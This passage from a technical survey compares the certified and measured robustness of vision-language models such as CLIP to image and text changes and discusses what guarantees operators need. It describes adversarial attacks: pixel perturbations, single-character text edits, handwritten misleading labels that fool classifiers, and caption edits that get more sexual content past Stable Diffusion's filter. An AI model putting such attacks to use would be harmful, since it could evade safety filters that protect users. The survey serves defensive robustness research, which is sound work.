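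Even this comparison ranks only the certificates. If the bound of 3 is loose and the image side's true constant is 0.5, that constant would support a radius of 0.6, twice the text radius. A tighter proof would then reverse the ranking without any change to the classifier.

### Pixels, synonym steps and a common unit

The image and text radii in the corollary are not directly comparable, even though both are ℓ1 norms. The image radius adds up changes in colour values, while the text radius adds up places on lists of synonyms.

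Which radius is larger depends on the scale used for colour values. At settings that researchers often use (σ = 0.25, ω = 0.1 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1), with colour values between 0 and 1, the image radius is 0.32 and the text radius is 16, as the corollary predicts. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same noise has a σ of about 64, and the image radius becomes about 82, which is larger than the text radius, even though the model, the picture and the guarantee have not changed.

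The text radius is just as adjustable. Zhang and colleagues set the width of a step on a synonym list to 1, but their theorem holds for any positive width. With a width of 0.01, the text radius of 16 steps becomes a distance of 0.16, half the original image radius.

Delattre and colleagues keep the two budgets separate. They report in an appendix that certified accuracy falls much faster as the image distance grows when the certificate also covers a single changed token. Inferring from this that text is the weaker input would be as unjustified as the inference in the corollary, because one token has no equivalent in pixels.

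Even if the two radii were expressed in a common unit, they would only be lower bounds. They would also apply to models that vote over noisy copies of the input, whereas the conclusion about sensitivity concerns the original model, which answers from a single input.

### Better arguments for fragile images

The conclusion could be true even though the proof fails. Wang and colleagues motivate the conclusion with a simplified decoder with one attention head. Attention combines image and text tokens through the same dot products, so any difference in robustness would have to come from the inputs. Because images vary almost continuously while text changes only in whole steps, they expect images to have more influence on the output within a small neighbourhood of the original input.

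An attacker has far more options with an image than with text. About 2,300 texts are one character edit away from "a photo of a cat". A CLIP-sized image has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by at most one step out of 255 gives about 10^71,820 possible pictures (fewer if some values are already at the end of the scale). A person would hardly notice the difference in any of them. An attacker can also combine many tiny pixel changes that all push the embedding in the same direction.

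However, text can only change in whole edits, which can either help or hurt its robustness. No text lies strictly between "cat" and "cut", so every text classifier is trivially robust to changes of less than one edit, but a single edit may move the embedding a long way. Stored images also have a smallest possible change, although it is very small.

A mathematical argument also links vulnerability to the number of input values. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures at the start of training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grows as the square root of the number of input values. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each input value, so an attacker who can change every value by a small amount ε can raise the loss by about ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times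 as many values as one of 32 by 32 pixels, so the same ε would have about seven times the effect.

This result says how large the slopes become, so it can show vulnerability, which an upper bound can't. But it has three limits as an argument about images and text:

- The proof applies before training, and training changes the slopes.
- The growth concerns small changes to every value, which the ℓ∞ norm measures. If the slope is spread evenly over d values, each is proportional to 1/√d, and the ℓ2 norm of the gradient doesn't grow with d at all.
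- Text inputs have many dimensions as well. In the CLIP version described earlier, 77 tokens with 512 numbers each make 39,424 input values. By the square-root rule, the larger size of the image would account for a factor of only about two.

The last comparison even assumes that an attacker can move word embeddings freely, which someone who can only type can't do.

In more recent experiments, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) consistently found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input values grows. It leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the architecture of neural networks. If the cause is the architecture, the effect may differ between image and text encoders.

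### Random noise against synonyms and paraphrases

Wang and colleagues also tested their hypothesis directly. They replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, added random noise to the image and measured the average change in the probabilities of the output tokens. The image noise had the larger effect.

The result depends on how strong the noise was, which the comparison doesn't state. The effect of noise ranges from none, when it is too weak to change a stored colour value, to large, when it is strong enough to hide the picture, so at some level it would match the effect of the synonyms. The experiment therefore shows only that one level of noise mattered more than one set of synonyms. Random noise is also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, since most of it moves the embedding in directions that do not affect the answer.

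*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when it paraphrased questions about pictures and separately made small changes to the pictures. In a Qwen model that encodes images and text together, paraphrases moved the input's embedding by an average cosine distance of 0.056, and image changes moved it by 0.012.

They also combined every paraphrase with every version of the picture and grouped the answers by meaning. If the wording of the question determines the answer, most answers in a group should come from the same paraphrase. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common paraphrase accounted for 54.3% of a group on average, and the most common picture version for 38.8%. The paraphrase share was also higher for three other models, though for Gemma 3 the gap was only 37.4% to 34.6%. These percentages are directly comparable only if there were equally many paraphrases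 and picture versions, because the most common option has a higher share by chance when there are fewer options.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found neither images nor text clearly more stable. They tested changes that should not affect the answer, such as shifting the picture by a few pixels or rephrasing the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the same answer under all the visual changes for more than 60% of the questions, and the same was true of the rephrasings. It kept the same answer under both kinds of change for about half. In one example, the model counted two butterflies in a photograph but changed its answer when the picture moved two pixels to the left. Like the small rotation mentioned earlier, this shift is barely visible but can have a large ℓ2 norm.

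A search for the most damaging changes also did not show that images are less robust than text. In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) asked four models to draw boxes around objects. Their program searched for combinations of image corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, and text changes, such as typos, synonyms and irrelevant additions. Changing only the image was never significantly more effective than changing only the text or changing both.

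The size of the difference depended on the model. On pictures with a single object, with empty answers counted as failures, text changes made Qwen3-VL fail in 93.7% of cases and image changes in 5.3%. For InternVL3.5, the figures were 87.5% and 78.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The search adjusted the strength of familiar corruptions instead of choosing each pixel separately, so these results do not rule out that the models are much more vulnerable to pixel-level attacks.

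### What a valid proof would need

No theorem can show that images have the smaller radius in every vision-language model, because a model could ignore the image and answer from the text alone. Changing the image would never alter that model's answer, but some changes to the text would. A valid theorem must therefore assume something about how strongly the model's answer depends on the image, and the assumption L ≥ 1 doesn't constrain that dependence.

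It would also have to prove opposite kinds of bound for the two inputs. For the image, it needs an upper bound U on the distance to a changed answer, which means showing that some picture within U really does change it. For the text, it needs a lower bound C, which a certificate can provide. If both distances use the same scale and U is below C, then

true image distance ≤ U < C ≤ true text distance,

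and the image is less robust for that input. A certificate for the image can't replace U, however small its radius is.

Deriving U from the encoder's properties requires a lower bound on how much the encoder expands changes. This bound can't hold in every direction, because CLIP compresses 150,528 colour values into 512 numbers, so many different pictures must have almost the same embedding. It only needs to hold along one path through the space of pictures, on which the embedding moves towards the decision boundary at a guaranteed minimum rate. If the embedding has to travel a distance R along that path to reach the boundary, and moves at least ℓ times as far as the picture, the answer changes within R/ℓ. For h(x) = 0.1x, ℓ is 0.1, which gives the correct distance of 5. A large Lipschitz constant alone is not enough, because the embedding may change fastest far from the picture in question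 or in a direction that leads away from the boundary.

For a single input, researchers can already obtain both bounds without a theorem. An attack that succeeds at an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 proves that the true image distance is at most 0.3. Checking every one-character edit can prove that the text distance is at least two edits. Deciding whether 0.3 is smaller than two edits still requires a justified common scale.

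Weissl and colleagues propose a score that puts image and text changes on the same scale from 0 to 1. It uses the loss of structural similarity for images and the normalised edit distance for text. By convention, a 5% loss of structural similarity then counts the same as a normalised edit distance of 5%. They warn that the image and text budgets in their search are not directly equivalent.

Human judgments could provide a better-founded scale for comparing image and text changes. In their human study, participants saw altered pictures and prompts and could refuse a task if either was too unclear. Across the four models, they accepted between 60% and 76% of the cases. Researchers could run a similar study and treat an image change and a text change as equally large if people reject them equally often.

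If changes are measured by how noticeable they are to people, the case that images are less robust than text is fairly strong, since an attacker can alter every pixel invisibly and most typos are visible. But some text changes are invisible too, such as the zero-width characters and the Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones in the search by Weissl and colleagues. A theorem based on visibility would have to count these as very small changes, even though they can split a word into entirely different tokens.

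## Measured differences between the modalities and what they mean in deployment

Researchers have measured how robust vision-language models are to image and text changes, and the weaker input varies with the model, the task and the size of the change. An operator often doesn't need a general ranking, because in many systems outsiders control only one of the inputs.

### Hardening one encoder or both

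To harden CLIP against attacks, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained its image and text encoders separately to give each attacked input the embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. Because the target embeddings come from the original model, a hardened encoder still works with the other encoder and with systems built on CLIP.

Training a text encoder this way requires attacking every caption in every batch. The training attack tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position where it does the most damage, and then tries 50 random characters there. It takes about 3 seconds for 128 captions, compared with 118 seconds for the stronger attack used for testing. In a short training run, the two attacks led to almost the same robustness.

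The table gives results for ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. The attacker can change each colour value by up to 2/255 on ImageNet and one character of the news text on AG-News. The AG-News classifier compares the text with one picture for each of the four topics, so it uses pictures the way image classification uses captions.

| Hardened encoder | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attack on image | AG-News, no attack | AG-News, attack on text |
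|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Hardening one encoder, image or text, did not help against attacks on the other. Hardening the text encoder alone lowered ImageNet accuracy by three points, because the captions act as the classifier's weights. The loss was larger when the training attacks could create new English words. In that case, ImageNet accuracy with a hardened image encoder fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. In a sample of ten ImageNet classes, the caption embeddings had moved closer together, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

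Images look far more fragile than text under these attacks, but the image attack is large compared with the radii that certificates reach. Its ℓ2 length can be about 3, while a majority vote over 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25 can certify a radius of at most 0.95. The text results also vary widely between datasets. Changing one character reduced the original model's accuracy from 71.2% to 6.8% on SST-2 film reviews and from 80.9% to 21.0% on Yelp reviews. Both tasks have two classes, so a classifier that always predicted the same class would score about 50% under any attack.

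Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks that change the image and text at once, and they warn that such attacks might still succeed against a model whose encoders are both hardened. Weissl and colleagues likewise conclude from their search that testing each input separately can miss combinations that cause failures.

### How far one edit moves a caption

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested image search, using 1,000 COCO captions as queries. The attack edits a query to bring its embedding closer to that of an unrelated text, without creating new English words. The original encoders ranked the correct image first for 49.1% of unedited queries, 37.3% of queries with one edit and 30.7% of those with two. With both encoders hardened, the figures were 48.7%, 45.1% and 40.2%.

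Another test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that contains the text encoder of ViT-L/14. Here the attack pushed each caption's embedding as far as possible from the original. After one edit, the average cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings was 0.56 for the original encoder and 0.87 for the hardened one.

These averages give lower limits on L_T, the most that one edit can move an embedding. At least one caption must have a cosine no higher than the average, and a cosine of 0.56 between unit vectors corresponds to a distance of 0.94. If the figures refer to CLIP's final embeddings, as the notation implies, L_T is at least 0.94 for the original encoder and 0.52 for the hardened one.

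In the earlier example with a margin of 0.06, certifying one edit in each of two captions required an L_T below 0.03. Neither encoder can be proven to meet that bound for all texts, because real captions exceed it. A certificate for CLIP's text input has to use another method, such as checking every edit to a particular caption or smoothing the encoder by random deletion.

### Ordinary rewordings of a search query

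Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, studied everyday variations in wording instead of attacks. They took 190 queries from TRECVID, a yearly evaluation of video search, and used seven CLIP-type models to rank about a million video frames for each query. Then they changed the queries in three ways:

- Surface edits changed the punctuation or the case of letters, or introduced typos.
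- Structural edits reduced the query to its keywords or nouns, in some tests with the words in random order.
- Rewordings replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased the whole query.

The paper's *instability* score measures how much each change altered the ranking, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for no overlap. The baseline instability, estimated by regression, was 0.568. Under the standard definition of the underlying measure, this means the two rankings share about 43% of their frames, averaged over different depths with more weight near the top. The formula printed in the paper would give two identical rankings an instability of about 0.95, so it probably contains a misprint.

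Structural edits and rewordings changed the rankings most. Shuffling the words had less effect than keeping only the nouns or keywords, which suggests that the models often don't use word order. Surface edits had less effect, but even adding a full stop to the end of a query could change the results.

These findings show that certificates based on edit distance mostly don't cover the rewordings with the largest effect on rankings, even though those rewordings keep the meaning. Adding a full stop is a single edit, so a certificate for one edit covers it, but a paraphrase can be dozens of edits away from the original query, beyond any text radius that seems achievable for a short query.

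One of the most stable models was the larger version, ViT-H/14, of a hardened encoder from Abad Rocamora and colleagues. Its training covered only character edits, and it remained sensitive to paraphrases and shortened queries.

Tran and Rossetto also measured *brittleness*, which is instability divided by the distance between the original and altered queries' embeddings. The models were most brittle to changes in punctuation and case. Part of this result may come from the use of cosine distance (one minus the cosine), which is roughly proportional to the square of the movement when an embedding moves only slightly. If an embedding moves a tenth as far and the ranking changes a tenth as much, the cosine distance is a hundred times smaller and the ratio is ten times higher. A model can therefore look brittle to small edits even when its rankings change in proportion to how far the embedding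 moves.

### A separate score for each input

*Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) computes an image score and a text score for generative models and presents both as certified radii. For the image score, an image generator turns random vectors into many variants of a picture, such as a portrait. The model under test receives each variant with prompts that tend to provoke toxic answers, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is toxic.

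To calculate the image score, the probability that each answer is toxic is subtracted from the probability that it is non-toxic, and negative results are replaced with zero. The score is the average result multiplied by √(π/2), so it can't exceed about 1.25. The text score uses the same formula, but the picture stays the same and a second generator paraphrases harmful requests.

| Model | Image score | Text score |
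|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 0.207 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 0.164 |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 0.342 |

MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP have lower text scores than image scores, while LLaVA has a lower image score than text score. Of the three models, LLaVA has the worst image score and the best text score.

The proof relies on the same fact as randomized smoothing, but the noise is in the generator's latent vector, the list of random numbers from which it builds a picture. LLaVA's image score of 0.243 can therefore serve only as a radius for shifts of that vector, even though it appears in the theorem as a radius for changes to the pixels.

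There is no simple conversion between changes to the latent vector and changes to the pixels, because the generator produces natural-looking pictures and a portrait with carefully chosen pixel noise may not correspond to any latent vector. The text score has the same problem, because the noise is in the paraphrase generator while the theorem covers changes to the output of a separate text encoder.

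Even for latent vectors, the guarantee is weaker than the theorem suggests. The proof only keeps the average above zero, and because negative results count as zero, this requires a non-toxic answer for only some of the variants. Keeping the average probability of a non-toxic answer above one half requires a smaller radius, which by the same argument is at most half the published score. Li and colleagues also average over the prompts, so a model can score high even if it has no margin on one of them.

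### Why the results do not give one ranking

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that images were less robust than news texts at the attack sizes they chose. Li and colleagues' scores show images to be less robust than text in one of three models. Tran and Rossetto changed only the text, so their results don't show which input is less robust.

The units differ, as they did in the previous section's comparison of radii. The tasks also differ, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and AG-News has four. The two Retention Scores use different prompts and different judges for the answers (a toxicity classifier for one, a language model for the other). The gap between LLaVA's scores of 0.243 and 0.342 could come from the prompts or the judge.

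Researchers have also spent much more effort on attacking images. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues compared in detail, 58 involve images or video. The larger number of known image attacks may partly reflect this imbalance.

### Which guarantee a system needs

The relevant certificate depends on who controls each input.

| System | What outsiders can change | Guarantee the operator needs |
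|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with the operator's captions | Picture | Image radius for those captions |
| Search in the operator's own collection | Query | Text radius for those pictures |
| Image generator | Prompt | Text radius for the category of the generated picture |
| Safety filter for user posts | Picture and text | Joint budget |
| Chatbot or robot | Picture, and often the request | Certificate for the final answer or action |

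If the operator writes the captions, only the image radius matters, however fragile the text encoder is. For ViT-L/14, hardening both encoders instead of only the image encoder lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 72.6% without attacks and from 47.6% to 46.0% under attack, so hardening the text encoder as well would be a mistake in this setting.

In a search engine with a fixed collection, only the text radius matters. Searchers usually want the right results, so the ordinary rewordings that Tran and Rossetto studied may matter more than the worst possible edit. If outsiders can upload pictures, someone could alter one to rank highly for popular queries, so the operator also needs an image radius for those queries. Uploaders and searchers rarely work together, but a typo in a query can still coincide with an altered picture, and only a joint certificate covers that case.

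In an image generator, the user may be the attacker. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that edits meant to distort a caption also made Stable Diffusion produce more pictures that its sexual-content filter flagged. After two edits, the flagged share rose from 0.64% to 2.16% with the original encoder and from 0.46% to 0.62% with the hardened one. But some edits should change the picture, such as one that turned "bear" into "beer".

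### Filters for user posts

A filter for posts that contain a picture and text needs a joint budget, because an attacker can change whichever input is easier or combine small changes to both. In the meme experiments of Delattre and colleagues, the certificates covered about three appended tokens on average. An attacker who can add a whole sentence can exceed this limit without changing the picture, so a larger image radius would not stop that attack.

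The operator sees a post only after any attack has taken place. Suppose the filter classifies a post as safe, with a certified radius of 0.5 for the picture. Any picture within 0.5 of this one would also pass with the same text. As Cullen and colleagues stress, a certificate can't show whether someone has altered an input. But if an attacker started from a picture that the filter would have flagged with that text, they must have changed it by at least 0.5.

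This reasoning requires a distance that is the same in both directions, such as ℓ2 distance or edit distance. A certificate against appended tokens does not cover removing tokens, so it does not limit what an attacker may have added to the post. The filter of Delattre and colleagues also certifies only "unsafe" answers, so a post it lets through has no certified radius.

### Generated answers and robot actions

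A certificate for the encoder inside a generative model does not cover the decoder's answer. The operator therefore has to certify the final output, as Seferis and colleagues do by voting on categories of answers.

*SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies the same approach to medical questions about images. Its certificate covers the most frequent final answer to a fixed question, but not the accompanying explanation or a reworded question.

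A robot makes many decisions in a row. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong in a task of 200 decisions can be nearly 20%. Dividing each certificate's chance of error by 200 restores 99.9% confidence for the whole task. For a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies with σ = 0.25, this reduces the certified radius only from 0.62 to 0.56. Time is the larger obstacle, since 1,000 copies took about 38 seconds per answer in tests by Seferis and colleagues.

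*CertVLA* (2026) certifies the control of robots with continuous movements against physical attacks on what the camera sees. It calibrates the guarantee over a whole episode instead of a single decision.

*RobustVLA* (2025) tested robot models under 17 kinds of disturbance to their actions, instructions, surroundings and observations. The models were least robust to disturbed actions, and those hardened against visual disturbances were no more robust to the other kinds.

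Apparent robustness to text can also be a defect, since a robot that ignored its instructions would have an unlimited text radius. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), rewording instructions lowered success rates by an average of 25.3 points, the second smallest drop among seven kinds of change. Further tests indicated that the models relied less on the instructions than expected and may have inferred the task from the scene.

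### What each protective measure costs

Fixing the captions or the prompt removes the text attack, but users can then ask only for what the operator foresaw. A compromise is a fixed template with a short field for the user. If the field holds at most three tokens, a certificate for three appended tokens covers everything a user can type there, so the field can't change the decision. This is useful in a filter, where added words should not get a harmful picture through, but not in search, where the query has to affect the results.

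The operator can also choose the noise for each input separately. Noise on an input that outsiders can't change lowers accuracy without adding needed protection. A classifier with fixed captions should therefore add noise only to the image, and a search engine with a fixed collection should add it only to the query.

Hardening the weaker encoder can reduce accuracy without attacks, by an amount that depends on the task. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues hardened both encoders, the average accuracy of ViT-L/14 across 13 image datasets rose from 0.0% to 41.3% under attack but fell from 71.6% to 66.3% without attacks. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, accuracy without attacks fell from 63.4% to 28.7%. An operator should therefore test a hardened encoder on the kind of images the system will receive.

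Hardening also doesn't produce a certificate, and it may not enlarge one. The training covered changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, but smoothing noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation about 32 times that limit. An encoder that withstands the small changes may therefore still fail on the noisy copies.

Finally, the system can decline to answer when it has no certificate. Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable basis for acting on a single input, because a certified answer may still be wrong. The operator could send uncertified inputs to a human reviewer. But an attacker who can't force a wrong answer may still force many refusals, which would overload the reviewers or block legitimate users.

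### Words in the picture and other uncovered changes

Even when an operator fixes the captions, an attacker can add words by writing them on an object in the picture. CLIP often classifies the picture by the written word instead of the object. *SCAM* (2025) tested this with photographs of objects that carry a misleading handwritten label. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 identified 99.1% of the objects correctly without the label and 40.1% with it. A SigLIP model fell from 99.7% to 84.1%, so the weakness varies greatly between dual encoders. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which examines the same attack on household robots, the average drop across the 99 models in *SCAM* was 26%.

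No image certificate discussed so far comes close to covering such a label. If a label fills 5% of a CLIP-sized image and changes the colour values there by 0.5 on average, the change has an ℓ2 norm of at least 43, while certified radii for CLIP are mostly below 1. Text certificates don't cover the label either, because the typed text stays the same.

Generative models inherit the problem from their image encoders. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces it to particular parts of the encoder that respond strongly to written words. Adjusting the attention weights in those parts improved the accuracy of several generative models on pictures with misleading text, without further training. This defence is empirical and provides no certified radius.

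Some invisible changes also fall outside the certified radius. Changing every colour value in a CLIP-sized image by 1/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5, which a radius of 0.5 does not cover.

### What a certificate report should state

A radius is hard to interpret without the conditions under which it holds. A report on certified robustness should state at least the following:

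- The distance, and which changes it counts. An ℓ2 radius, a number of word edits and a number of appended tokens guarantee different things.
- The space in which the distance applies. For images, this means the original file or the resized picture, with the scale of the colour values.
- The threshold for a decision, such as a majority of the votes. If the threshold is much lower, as in the meme filter, the report also needs the rate of false alarms on harmless inputs.
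- The type and level of noise on each input, and the number of noisy copies.
- The statistical confidence, and whether it applies to one input or to a whole series of decisions.
- The inputs that stayed fixed, including the exact captions or prompt.
- The share of test inputs that were both correct and certified, and the share for which the system declined to answer.

For a hypothetical image classifier, the result could read: "With our 20 captions fixed, the classifier's label is correct and certified for 62% of 1,000 test photographs against changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.25, measured after resizing and with colour values from 0 to 1. The classifier takes a majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph (σ = 0.25) and declines to answer for 9% of the photographs. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong."

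Cullen and colleagues suggest also reporting information that puts the radius in context. A radius of 2 may contain many other ordinary pictures in one dataset and none in another, so the typical distance between pictures of different classes would help a reader judge its size. They also ask researchers to report computing time, memory use and how well the work runs in parallel, because these differ greatly between methods. In 2025 they described certification research as still at a low level of technological readiness.

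They also recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker can learn from a certificate which altered inputs can't succeed, and so narrow the search for one that can. An operator can publish the overall figures and keep the radius of each individual input private.
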